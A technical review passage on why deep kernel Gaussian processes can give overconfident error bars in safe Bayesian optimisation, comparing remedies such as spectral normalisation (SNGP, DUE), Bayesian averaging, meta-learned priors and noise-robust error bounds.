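Deep kernels can clearly work on small datasets, but Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022) write in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* that there is no clear consensus on how to train them. Their evidence that deep kernels risk overfitting small datasets comes from Ober and colleagues.

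### Interval coverage near and far from the data

Coverage, the share of true values that fall inside a model's intervals, is easier to interpret than log likelihood because 95 per cent intervals should contain 95 per cent of the true values. In *Optimal Recovery Meets Bayesian Learning*, Verbii (2026) measured coverage for a deep additive-kernel network published in 2025. This network applies Gaussian processes to learned features, as deep kernel learning does, but it also treats some of its weights as uncertain, so its results are evidence about a closely related method.

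Verbii tested the published model and a version with a corrected training objective on a diabetes dataset. In one experiment, Verbii split the data randomly into training and test sets. In the other, Verbii ordered the readings along a random direction in input space, trained on the first 70 per cent and tested on the remaining 30 per cent. The second experiment requires a model to predict beyond its training data, as a safe search does.

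| Test inputs | Published model | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Beyond the training data | 68.5% | 70.3% |

If the errors were Gaussian and centred on zero, the intervals would need to be about 1.3 times as wide on familiar inputs, and nearly twice as wide beyond the data, to cover 95 per cent of the values. The fault on familiar inputs is modest compared with the full-batch results on Boston. The loss of coverage beyond the data is more serious for safety, since the intervals missed about 30 per cent of the values there instead of 5 per cent.

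These averages come from only two random seeds at several levels of added noise. The network also did well on another dataset, Yacht, even beyond the training data. Its intervals there had a better combined score for width and misses than those of every alternative designed to guarantee coverage. Yacht's output is very easy to predict from its inputs, which may explain the difference.

A one-dimensional task shows the variance away from the data more clearly. Verbii trained the network on points with a gap between them. The network's 95 per cent band stayed flat instead of widening, both inside the gap and past the last point. Past the last point, coverage fell below 95 per cent in all ten repetitions.

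In the same task, the network typically overestimated the measurement noise, by a factor of 1.76 in the median repetition. Its error bars were therefore too narrow because they failed to grow with distance, not because it underestimated the noise. A good score on familiar inputs would not reveal this failure. Verbii's comparisons did not include a Gaussian process with a stationary kernel, so they do not show how much of the loss comes from the learned features.

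### From missed intervals to constraint violations

The coverage on the diabetes data gives a rough idea of how such error bars would affect the SafeOpt rule. If the bars are half as wide as they should be, a bound set at $\beta=2$ is only about one true standard deviation below the mean. With symmetric Gaussian errors, the true value would then lie below the lower bound at about 15 per cent of inputs, rather than the 2.3 per cent expected if the error bars were correct. At a steep drop, the errors would not be symmetric, because a model trained on the safe side predicts values that are too high.

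This differs from the rate of violations because an input whose true value is below the lower bound is unsafe only if that value is also below the threshold, and it causes a violation only if the search tests it. A search that stays well inside a flat safe region could avoid violations even with poor error bars, but one that moves towards the boundary would encounter the worst errors more often than they occur in a random test set.

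The experiments by Ober, Chen, Li, Verbii and their colleagues have no safety threshold, so they do not measure constraint violations. The violations that Fiedler and colleagues counted came from searches with a fixed kernel and were due to $\beta$. To attribute violations to a deep kernel, an experiment would have to run the same safe search with a deep kernel and a stationary one on functions with known unsafe regions, refit both as readings arrive, and keep $\beta$ the same.

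## Ways to keep deep kernels from becoming overconfident

Researchers have tried four approaches to preventing overconfidence in deep kernels: limiting how much the network can distort distances, averaging over many networks, changing how the network is trained, and learning its features from other tasks. Most tests of these approaches measure prediction scores or the detection of unfamiliar images. Researchers have counted violations in a safe search only when testing features learned from other tasks.

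### A limit on how far distances can change

Features can't collapse if the network has to keep distances roughly as they were. The usual requirement is that the network $g$ be bi-Lipschitz, which means that two positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ satisfy

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \le\ \lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert\ \le\ L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, so the Gaussian process on the features still widens its error bars away from the data. The upper limit stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features, which helps the model generalise.

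Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe three ways to keep the features from changing too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss to discourage this, but it is only a soft constraint, and training is sensitive to its weight. A reversible network can guarantee the condition but uses much more memory and can be hard to train. They chose the third method, which combines residual connections with spectral normalisation.

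A residual layer adds a correction to its input, so its output is $x+r(x)$. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights inside $r$ to limit their largest singular value, the most by which they can stretch any vector. If this keeps the change in $r$ to at most $c$ times the change in $x$, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \le\ \lVert x+r(x)-x'-r(x')\rVert\ \le\ (1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

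If $c$ is below 1, the layer can't map two different inputs to the same point. A stack of $m$ such layers multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between $(1-c)^m$ and $(1+c)^m$.

### SNGP and DUE

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP normalises the hidden weights of an ordinary residual network and replaces its output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The approximation passes the features through a fixed set of random cosine functions and learns one weight for each. At each training step, the algorithm updates the weights by gradient descent, normalises the hidden ones, and updates the matrix from which it computes the variance. A later version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*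 (2022), presents the method as a practical baseline that needs few changes to normal training rather than as a more exact Gaussian process.

Using a fixed number of cosine functions causes a different kind of overconfidence. Enough readings determine all the weights of these functions, so the model's variance shrinks everywhere, even where it has no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional function with a gap in the training inputs. SNGP had wide error bars in the gap after 1,000 readings, but after a million they were as narrow in the gap as next to the data. A safe search with a few tens of tests has far too few readings to reach that point.

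Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) avoids the problem by summarising the data with inducing points, representative points whose positions it learns. This keeps the variance behaviour of a full Gaussian process. DUE also normalises the network's batch-normalisation layers, which SNGP leaves alone and which can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. It needs no pretraining, and on CIFAR-10 images it ran only 3 per cent slower than a standard classifier.

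Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested whether models trained on CIFAR-10 could recognise photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. They scored each model by the chance that it was less certain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. One earlier deep kernel scored 0.498 with an unconstrained network and 0.959 with a constrained one. Another scored 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. But the unconstrained models used a different type of network, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

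### Where the proof and the evidence fall short

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), some of whom had worked on DUE, found a gap in its justification. Their paper, *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, proves that no function with fewer outputs than inputs can be bi-Lipschitz. Image networks produce features with fewer dimensions than their input, so the proof for residual layers doesn't apply to the whole network. Most users also set $c$ above 1 because it works better, which removes the lower limit even for a single layer.

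A deep kernel that maps two controller gains to one continuous feature can become overconfident. On any circle of settings, the feature has the same value at some pair of diametrically opposite points. A noise-free test at one of them would therefore reduce the model's standard deviation at the other to zero.

Smith and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the constraint still helps with images. Shrinking an image discards fine detail but keeps coarse differences. They prove that a normalised residual block preserves the coarse difference between two images if the images differ mostly in coarse detail. For the whole network, that condition would have to hold at every layer before the image shrinks, which they have not proved and don't expect to prove without further assumptions.

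An engineer who tunes a few gains can avoid this objection by using at least as many features as inputs and keeping $c$ below 1. The evidence of poor calibration is harder to dismiss. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested SNGP and several related methods on images that gradually became less like the training data, through added corruption or changed driving conditions in a simulator. The methods detected unfamiliar images well, but many were poorly calibrated under these shifts. Postels and colleagues left out DUE because they expected it to add little to the results for SNGP.

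A model can recognise that an input is unfamiliar and still give it an error bar of the wrong size, and the size matters for the SafeOpt rule. Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya (2023), in *Guided Deep Kernel Learning*, compared DUE with an ordinary deep kernel on CIFAR-10, using only familiar kinds of images. They found the same average log likelihood ($-0.19$) and calibration error (0.03) for both, and they write that the two were often equivalent in their experiments.

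### The cost at a steep boundary

At a safety boundary, a deep kernel's network should pull the two sides apart, but the constraint limits how far it can do so. In the running example, the safety function drops from 1 to $-1$ at $x=0.25$, and a test at 0.20 has returned 1. Suppose the lengthscale in feature space is 0.2 and the network has five residual layers, about as many as *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* uses in a recent application of the constraint. The table gives the range of lower bounds that the constraint allows at the unsafe input 0.26, with $\beta=2$.

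| Limit $c$ per layer | Factor by which distances can change | Lower bound, features as close as allowed | Lower bound, features as far apart as allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 to 1.61 | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 to 7.59 | 0.98 | −1.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.00001 to 24.8 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

A stationary kernel on the original input gave a lower bound of 0.37. Even the strictest limit in the table therefore lets the network be more overconfident than the kernel it replaces. In theory, the looser limits would prevent a complete collapse, but they allow features so close together that the error bar almost vanishes.

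The strict limit also prevents the network from representing the drop. With $c=0.1$, the most favourable network barely excludes 0.26 after the test at 0.20. If the search then tests 0.24 and reads 1, that reading alone gives 0.26 a lower bound of at least 0.67 under any network within the limit. With $c=0.5$, some networks could still exclude 0.26 after that reading.

The same restriction limits how much a feature can reduce the RKHS norm. Under the exponential kernel, a linear drop of 2 over a width of 0.01 adds 40 to the squared norm. A single feature that stretches the drop as much as possible reduces this to 25 with $c=0.1$ and to 5.3 with $c=0.5$. A function with a true jump still has an infinite norm because the feature cannot remove the jump.

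These figures also assume that the lengthscale stays at 0.2. Making it ten times longer has the same effect on the correlations as moving all the features ten times closer together. The constraint on the network doesn't prevent this, and fitting level readings tends to lengthen the lengthscale. DUE initially sets the lengthscale to the average distance between features, but then trains it along with the other parameters. A safe search therefore also needs a firm upper limit on the lengthscale.

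### Averaging over many networks

A single trained network is only one guess about which inputs are similar. Bayesian averaging instead puts a prior on the weights and combines the predictions of many networks that are plausible given the readings, so the error bar widens where these networks disagree.

Ober and colleagues tried this on the one-dimensional dataset that their deep kernel had badly overfitted. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the weights together with the lengthscales, signal variance and noise. This method simulates physical trajectories through the parameter space and accepts or rejects each endpoint so that the draws follow the posterior. They discarded the first 10,000 draws and kept every tenth of the next 1,000.

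The jagged fit disappeared. The error bars were narrow near the data and, at the edges of the range, even wider than those of an ordinary Gaussian process. The method also avoided overfitting on a smaller subset of the readings. It fixes the toy problem more clearly than the other methods do, and its success suggests that using a single set of weights caused much of the harm, whatever the exact role of the marginal likelihood's complexity penalty.

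Each draw took 20 steps, and every step needed a gradient over all the readings, for a total of about 220,000 gradients, compared with 10,000 for the single deep kernel. This is practical with 200 readings, and a safe search has fewer. Ober and colleagues had tens of thousands of photographs in some experiments, too many for this method, so there they switched to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary minibatch training and saves the weights at different points in training as samples. They expected it to approximate the posterior less accurately than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

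The table compares Langevin sampling with the earlier results for a single deep kernel, using batches of 100 in both cases.

| Test measure | Single deep kernel | Averaged deep kernel | Averaged plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from faces: root mean squared error | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Age from faces: log likelihood | −4.74 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10: log likelihood | −1.13 | −1.11 | −1.89 |
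| CIFAR-10: calibration error | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

A model with an error of 0.16 and the same well-chosen standard deviation for every face photograph would have a log likelihood of 0.41. The averaged deep kernel's score of 0.42 therefore suggests that its error bars were about the right size. The averaged plain network did almost as well, so averaging accounts for most of this improvement. On CIFAR-10, the single deep kernel already had better uncertainty scores than the averaged plain network, and averaging improved it only slightly.

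Langevin sampling adds little computation to training, but the model has to store every sampled network and run all of them for each prediction. Ober and colleagues drew one sample every second pass through the data for 100 passes, which gave 50 networks.

In the boundary example, suppose some sampled networks map the inputs 0.20 and 0.26 to almost the same point, with a standard deviation of 0.05 at 0.26, while the others separate them completely. Once the separating networks make up more than about 10 per cent of the posterior, the averaged lower bound at 0.26 falls below zero and the unsafe input is excluded.

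That share has to come from the prior on the weights, since one reading isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of network, and further level readings make the kind that keeps inputs together more probable. The wide error bars in the toy problem show that the prior of Ober and colleagues, with variance 1 for each weight, worked for that dataset, but not that it gives a sudden drop enough probability.

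### Scoring only the later readings

Another approach is to keep a single network but change the objective that trains it. The probability of a dataset is a product of predictions, each reading given those before it. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, point out that the early factors measure how well the model predicts before it has learned much. A flexible model can score badly on these and still predict well later. They therefore drop the early factors and maximise the conditional marginal likelihood,

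$$\log p(y_m,\dots,y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{m-1})=\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

In their regression tests with deep kernels, they set $m$ so that the model conditions on 90 per cent of the readings and the objective measures how well it predicts the other 10 per cent. This gave better predictions than the ordinary marginal likelihood when there was little training data, but the difference disappeared as the data grew. It also reduced errors when they trained a deep kernel on one task and used it on a related one, such as estimating head poses for people who were not in the training photographs.

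Lotfi and colleagues don't present the conditional marginal likelihood as a cure for overconfidence. They distinguish underfitting, which occurs when the objective penalises a flexible prior too much, from overfitting, which occurs when a single fitted value ignores the uncertainty about a parameter. The conditional version helps with underfitting but still ignores that uncertainty. On 100 datasets they generated from an ordinary Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 4, the marginal likelihood consistently overestimated the lengthscale, especially with fewer than 20 readings. The conditional version also overestimates it, which would make the safe set too large in a safe search.

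The conditional marginal likelihood does not remove the reward for correlating similar readings either. For two noise-free readings of 1, with the signal variance fixed at 1, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.99 increases the log marginal likelihood by 2.46. The conditional version increases by the same amount, because it drops only the first reading's factor, which does not depend on the correlation.

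Achituve and colleagues report a similar limit for an objective that scores each held-out reading given a training subset. This objective still led to overfitting and overconfidence on three small datasets. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization"*, an ICLR blog post, also challenges the assumptions behind the conditional marginal likelihood and examines how well it works in deep learning.

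### Training the network first and freezing it

A simpler option is to train the network on squared error, freeze its weights, and fit only the Gaussian process on its features. Maximizing the marginal likelihood then adjusts just a few kernel parameters and cannot move individual inputs closer together in feature space.

Ober and colleagues used 5,000 handwritten digits and full-batch training to test whether freezing a pretrained network prevents overfitting. When they trained the network and the Gaussian process together, the model overfitted significantly. With the network frozen, the model had a worse training loss but did not overfit, and its test accuracy was the best by a small margin. On CIFAR-10, larger batches had harmed the jointly trained model, but they raised the frozen version's test log likelihood from $-1.14$ to $-1.07$, so the frozen version did not need the noise of small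 batches to prevent overfitting.

The results on faces are less clear. On the original photographs, the frozen model's test log likelihood was $-7.55$ with batches of 100 and $-5.36$ with batches of 200. The standard errors were 3.42 and 4.78, too large to tell whether freezing did better than joint training. Both scores still imply that the model's error bars were several times too narrow.

If pretraining gave safe and unsafe inputs the same features, the Gaussian process can't separate them, and freezing the network's weights doesn't fix this. The network also can't learn about the safety boundary if its only pretraining data are 30 readings from a flat safe region.

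### An infinitely wide network as a guide

Achituve and colleagues use a second model to help set the deep kernel's confidence. This model is a Gaussian process, the limit of the distribution over functions computed by a randomly initialised network as its layers grow infinitely wide. A formula gives its kernel, so the infinite network needs no training. The model tends to have reliable error bars but often predicts less accurately than a trained network.

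Their method, guided deep kernel learning, computes the infinite network's kernel once and then repeats the following steps:

1. It splits the readings at random into two groups, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
2. For each input in $D_2$, it uses the readings in $D_1$ to compute the prediction of the deep kernel, $q$, and that of the guide, $p$.
3. It adjusts the deep kernel to reduce the average over $D_2$ of

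$$-\mathbb E_{q(f)}\big[\log p(y\mid f)\big]+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(f)\,\Vert\,p(f)\big].$$

The first term rewards predictions that agree with the reading $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the deep kernel's prediction, including its width, is from the guide's. The weight $\eta$ sets the balance between them, from only fitting the readings at zero to only matching the guide at very large values.

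On three small regression datasets, the ordinary deep kernel was accurate but had poor test log likelihoods, about $-550$ on Boston house prices. The guided version matched the better of the deep kernel and the infinite network in both accuracy and log likelihood. It also matched or beat every alternative on three high-dimensional datasets with 50 to 800 training examples. On CIFAR-10, it was the best calibrated with 200 or more examples and second to the infinite network with fewer. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, its calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary deep kernel.

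These are the strongest small-data results for a single trained network, and the method does not restrict the network's design. The guide's kernel takes the most computation because it must be calculated separately for every pair of training inputs, but this matters little with a few tens of readings. Predictions take the same amount of computation as with any deep kernel.

For a safe search, the weakness is that the objective compares the two models only at inputs in $D_2$, which have all been tested already. If all the tests lie in the flat region, the guide corrects error bars within that region and affects those beyond the drop only through the weights the two regions share. The experiments also used random test splits, which provide little evidence about predictions beyond the data.

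### Features learned from related tasks

The remaining approach is meta-learning, which uses data from a collection of tasks to do better on a new one. If an engineer has already tuned similar machines, data from those machines can show what kind of boundary to expect, which readings from the new machine alone can't.

In 2022, Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato introduced an adaptive deep kernel for predicting molecular properties from laboratory assays that each test only a small number of molecules. All the assays share one feature network, but the lengthscale, signal variance and noise are fitted to each assay separately. Training adjusts the network so that the model predicts each assay's held-out molecules well after this separate fit. Fitting a new assay then changes only these few kernel parameters, which leaves little room to overfit its readings. The network could still overfit the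 collection of training assays if there are too few of them.

The 2025 paper on theory-informed deep kernels learns a kernel from synthetic tasks instead of past measurements. It generates the tasks from a theory of how the visual system encodes images, then uses the kernel to predict the responses of cells in the mouse retina. For a safety function, a simulator could supply examples of steep drops that are too risky to measure, though the learned boundary would be only as realistic as the simulator.

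*Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) applies meta-learning directly to safe search. Its method, SaMBO, first chooses a lengthscale and signal variance for an ordinary stationary kernel. For each past task, it conditions the model on the first *n* readings and checks the model's intervals against the rest, for every possible *n*. At each of 20 confidence levels between 80 and 100 per cent, the intervals must contain at least the stated share of the later readings. Among the kernels that pass for all tasks, SaMBO looks for the one with the narrowest error bars.

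This check suits a safe search better than a random split because later readings often lie further out than earlier ones. Longer lengthscales and smaller variances almost always make the intervals less reliable, so if one setting fails, others with longer lengthscales and smaller variances can be ruled out too. In an example with robot data, the search for these settings found a nearly optimal pair after 20 trials.

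SaMBO then uses the past tasks to train neural networks for the mean and the kernel, with a method called F-PACOH from Rothfuss and others' *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* (2021). For $n$ tasks with datasets $D_i$ of $T_i$ readings each, it minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\frac{1}{T_i}\ln p_\theta(D_i)+\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{nT_i}\right)\mathbb E_X\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\theta(f_X)\,\Vert\,p_0(f_X)\big]\right).$$

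The first term is the marginal likelihood of each task under the learned prior $p_\theta$. The second term penalises differences between that prior and the stationary one, $p_0$, at inputs $X$ drawn at random from the whole range. Unlike the guided method, this penalty therefore covers inputs not tested in any task. Where past data provide little information, the learned prior returns to the stationary kernel and its wider error bars.

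Rothfuss and colleagues tested SaMBO on two families of synthetic functions and on a high-precision positioning system for inspecting semiconductor wafers, both simulated and real. On the positioning system, they tuned three controller gains under a constraint that limited potentially damaging vibration. The constraint was highly non-smooth, so this test resembles a problem with a steep safety boundary more closely than most tests do. The past data came from runs of SafeOpt with cautious settings and contained only safe readings.

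SaMBO had no safety violations in any of the four environments and found good settings much faster than SafeOpt and GoOSE, a related method that expands the safe set only where this may improve performance. SafeOpt and GoOSE also avoided violations, using stationary kernels with parameters chosen by SaMBO's first step. The experiments therefore show that the learned prior added speed without a visible loss of safety, but not that it is safer than a well-chosen stationary kernel.

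Each evaluation covered at least four new tasks with five random seeds. If 20 independent runs produce no violation, violations could still occur in up to 14 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. The method also needed a lot of earlier data, with 400 readings from each of 20 tasks for the positioning system. Rothfuss and colleagues warn that it may fail to ensure safety if there is too little past data or if the new task differs systematically from the old ones.

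### What each cure assumes

These methods address different problems, and several could be combined. The table separates error bars that are too narrow near the data from those that don't widen away from it.

| Cure | What it assumes | Overconfidence it addresses | Main remaining risk in a safe search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limits (SNGP, DUE) | Distances between inputs are meaningful, and the features keep every dimension | Away from the data | The fitted lengthscale grows, or the limit is too strict to represent the drop |
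| Averaging over networks | The prior on the weights allows for sudden changes | Near and away from the data | Level readings leave too few networks that separate the two sides |
| Conditional marginal likelihood | There are enough readings to score some given the rest | Neither directly, since it mainly corrects underfitting | The single fitted kernel is still treated as certain |
| Pretraining and freezing | Pretraining data reveal the differences that matter | Near the data, when joint training causes it | The frozen features already merge safe and unsafe inputs |
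| Infinite-width guide | The guide's own error bars are reliable | Near the data | The objective never compares the models at untested inputs |
| Meta-learned prior (SaMBO) | Many past tasks resemble the new one | Near and away from the data | The new boundary is steeper or lies in a different place |

When there are no data from similar machines, averaging over networks looks like the best of these options, because the small number of readings that makes a deep kernel risky also reduces the compute needed for sampling. When data from many similar machines are available, the meta-learned prior has the most direct evidence. In both cases, the baseline for comparison is a stationary kernel with carefully chosen parameters, which was just as safe in the positioning experiments.

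## What a safety guarantee needs when the kernel is learned

The bound that gives $\beta$ applies to deep kernels as well as stationary ones, but only under three conditions. The engineer must fix the kernel before seeing the readings, the true safety function must belong to that kernel's function space, and the engineer must know an upper limit $B$ on that function's RKHS norm. Training a network on the readings violates the first condition and makes the other two much harder to check.

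### Why the kernel has to be independent of the noise

The posterior mean at $x$ is a weighted sum of the readings. The weights $w(x)=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_n(x)$ depend only on the kernel, the assumed noise variance and the tested inputs. If each reading is the true value $f(x_i)$ plus noise $v_i$, the prediction error is

$$\mu_n(x)-f(x)=\Big[\sum_i w_i(x)f(x_i)-f(x)\Big]+\sum_i w_i(x)\,v_i.$$

The part in brackets is the error that would remain without noise, and it is at most $B\sigma_n(x)$. The rest comes from the noise. With a fixed kernel, independent noise terms with mean zero largely cancel in this sum, and the bound relies on that. The proof allows each test location, but not the kernel, to depend on earlier readings. If the kernel depends on the readings, the weights depend on the noise, and the noise terms may no longer cancel.

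As an extreme example, suppose the true function is zero everywhere. Its norm is zero under every kernel, so $B=1$ is valid whatever the network does. An engineer runs 200 tests with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. A very flexible network, trained to make the readings more probable, then maps all inputs with positive readings to one point and all inputs with negative readings to another, far away.

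The model now predicts about 0.08 for one group and $-0.08$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01, as if each prediction were the average of 100 independent errors. The predictions are wrong by 8 standard deviations, but the formula for $\beta$ allows only 6.3 with a signal variance of 1 and a failure probability of 1 per cent. With 30 tests the error would be 3.1 standard deviations, already more than the usual settings of 2 and 3. Real networks rarely sort noise this cleanly, but the jagged fits of Ober and colleagues show a milder form of the same problem.

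One remedy is to train the network on some of the readings and compute the posterior from others. This split does little harm when there are thousands of readings, but it would take away a large share of the data in a search with 30 tests. Another remedy is to choose the kernel from a finite library and make the bound hold for all the kernels in it at once, as Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges did with input warps.

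### The norm depends on the network

Every function in a deep kernel's space takes the same value at any two inputs with identical features. If the network maps a safe input and an unsafe one to the same features, the true safety function is outside the space and no finite norm bound $B$ is valid.

Bringing the inputs close together is nearly as bad. If a kernel with unit variance gives two inputs a correlation of $\rho$, a function that equals 1 at one input and $-1$ at the other has a norm of at least $\sqrt{2/(1-\rho)}$. In the running example, the safety function drops from 1 to $-1$ between 0.20 and 0.26. A stationary kernel with a lengthscale of 0.2 gives a minimum norm of 6.7. Applying the same kernel to features 0.01 apart raises the minimum to 40, and features one unit apart lower it to 1.4. The reading of 1 at 0.20 shows only that the norm is at least 1 in each case, so the engineer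 can't use it to tell which of these values applies.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express an RKHS norm. Some work for any kernel, but they need exact function values and in practice give only lower bounds on the norm, while safety requires an upper bound. For stationary kernels, the norm can also be written as a weighted integral over the function's frequencies. This helps intuition, but they know of no practical case where anyone has used it to turn engineering knowledge into a number. A deep kernel is generally not stationary in the original inputs, so that formula can't be used.

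They also tested SafeOpt with only the lengthscale wrong, giving it a Matérn kernel with a lengthscale four times too long and the correct norm for the true lengthscale. They report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the worst function cannot have a lower violation rate than the average, though both are far above the permitted 1 per cent. In a deep kernel, the network adds thousands of other parameters that can be wrong.

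### Control synthesis with deep kernels

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, replace the norm bound with a different assumption: that the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process with the learned kernel. They consider a system whose next state depends on its current state, a chosen action and Gaussian noise. The aim is a control strategy that completes a task, such as reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle, with a guaranteed probability. Their method has four steps:

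1. Train a network to predict the next state, freeze it, and fit the remaining kernel parameters by maximum likelihood.
2. Divide the state space into regions. For each region, compute a box that contains the network's output for every state in it, and from that box the possible range of the posterior mean and variance.
3. Convert these ranges into lower and upper limits on the probability of moving from each region to each other region. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose transition probabilities are known only within limits.
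4. Use existing software to find the strategy with the best worst-case probability of success, then split the regions where the limits are too far apart and repeat.

These steps account for the posterior variance but can't detect when it is too small, so the final probability is only as reliable as the learned model.

The study compared seven models. One was a stationary Gaussian process. Two used a network for the mean and a stationary Gaussian process for the network's error. The other four were deep kernels, which differed in how many network outputs each Gaussian process received and in whether the network trained on all the data or only on the readings used for the posterior.

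For each action, the networks were trained on 1,000 readings for a two-dimensional system, 10,000 for a three-dimensional car model and 50,000 for a five-dimensional one. Only 100, 400 and 250 of these readings, respectively, were used to compute the posterior. The kernel was not independent of the noise in these readings because the network had been trained on them, though they were a small part of its training data.

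On the three-dimensional car, the stationary model's largest error was 1.85, but its largest standard deviation anywhere was 0.53, so its worst prediction was off by at least 3.5 standard deviations. The best deep kernel, which gave each Gaussian process only the matching network output, had a largest error of 0.09 and a largest standard deviation of 0.15. When its network trained on only the 400 posterior readings, its largest error was 0.17, so the extra training data explain only part of the improvement over the stationary model.

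For an overtaking task with this car, the deep kernel certified a success probability of at least 95 per cent from 43 per cent of the state space, compared with 37 per cent for the stationary kernel. The computation took about 7.5 hours instead of 82.

Reed and colleagues warn that a poorly trained network can make the kernel underestimate uncertainty. For one of the four actions in the two-dimensional system, the true value lay within two standard deviations of only 21 per cent of the deep kernel's predictions. Adding a layer or changing the training settings raised this to over 95 per cent. They could find the fault because they knew the true system. An engineer working with a real machine would need fresh readings from the whole operating range to find it, and in a safe search some of those readings would be unsafe to collect.

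### Error bounds for bounded noise

A year later, the same researchers returned to the norm bound. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, assume that the noise never exceeds a known limit $\sigma_v$, averages zero and is independent between readings. They also assume a known $B$. Treating the two parts of the prediction error separately, they prove that at any given input, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

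$$|\mu_n(x)-f(x)|\le\sigma_n(x)\sqrt{B^2-c}+\sigma_v\lVert w(x)\rVert\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

The number $c$ measures how much of the norm the readings already account for. A computer finds $c$ by searching all noise values within the limit for the one that makes it smallest. The engineer can also freely choose the noise variance in the posterior formulas, which makes the error bars tighter.

A second version holds with certainty. It replaces the last term with $\sigma_v\sum_i|w_i(x)|$, the largest effect that noise within the limit can have. Because this term covers every possible set of noise values within the limit, the kernel need not be independent of the readings. The engineer can fit it to the same readings, as long as $B$ is a valid bound on the norm for the fitted kernel.

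The table compares these bounds for a squared-exponential kernel and a deep kernel. Each figure is a sum over the system's outputs, averaged over 10,000 test inputs. The older bound is Abbasi-Yadkori's.

| System and kernel | Actual error | Certain bound | 95% bound | Older 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D nonlinear, stationary | 0.09 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 7.47 |
| 2D nonlinear, deep | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 3.79 |
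| 3D car, stationary | 0.10 | 1.96 | 1.13 | 9.61 |
| 3D car, deep | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 2.82 |
| 5D car, stationary | 0.51 | 10.33 | 5.60 | 14.0 |
| 5D car, deep | 0.06 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 4.34 |

The deep kernel makes every bound in the table tighter, by a factor of about 2 to 12. This is partly because its network trained on 1,000 readings for the two-dimensional system and 10,000 for each car, while the stationary kernel used only the 200 to 400 readings in the posterior. The comparison with the older bound is also somewhat unfair, because Reed and colleagues replaced the determinant in that bound with a term that grows in proportion to the number of readings, which usually makes it looser than the formula for $\beta$ given earlier.

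The deep kernel's figures depend on a value of $B$ that nobody has proved. Reed and colleagues think a well-behaved deep kernel could keep the norm bound of the stationary kernel inside it. They rely on an earlier result linking the norm to the smallest kernel value between any two inputs, which a network tends to raise. In a check on 50,000 random test points, the smallest value was higher for the deep kernel than for the stationary one in every system they compared.

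But higher correlation does not always lower the norm, as the boundary example showed. The claim is more plausible if the network has learned to predict the function itself, because its features then change wherever the function does. Learning this requires training data from both sides of any drop, and Reed and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the whole domain. They also chose the size of each network by checking when the error bounds remained valid, and a safe search cannot check this beyond its boundary.

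### Bounds that hold at every input together

The 95 per cent in the table applies to each input separately, but a safe search compares many inputs with the threshold, so all the bounds must hold at once. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap in the 2024 result and closes it for a known kernel. It bounds the noise term at all points of a fine grid at once, then uses the kernel's smoothness to cover the inputs between them.

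The bound by Teutsch and colleagues also treats noise more sensibly far from the data. The Abbasi-Yadkori bound multiplies the whole posterior standard deviation by a noise factor, even in unexplored regions where the noise in distant readings hardly affects the prediction. Teutsch and colleagues instead use the weights $w(x)$, which are small in those regions. Their bound gave smaller error bars than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every main comparison. But with few readings, as is usual in safe searches, a 2021 bound by Fiedler and others was sometimes up to 7.5 per cent tighter than theirs.

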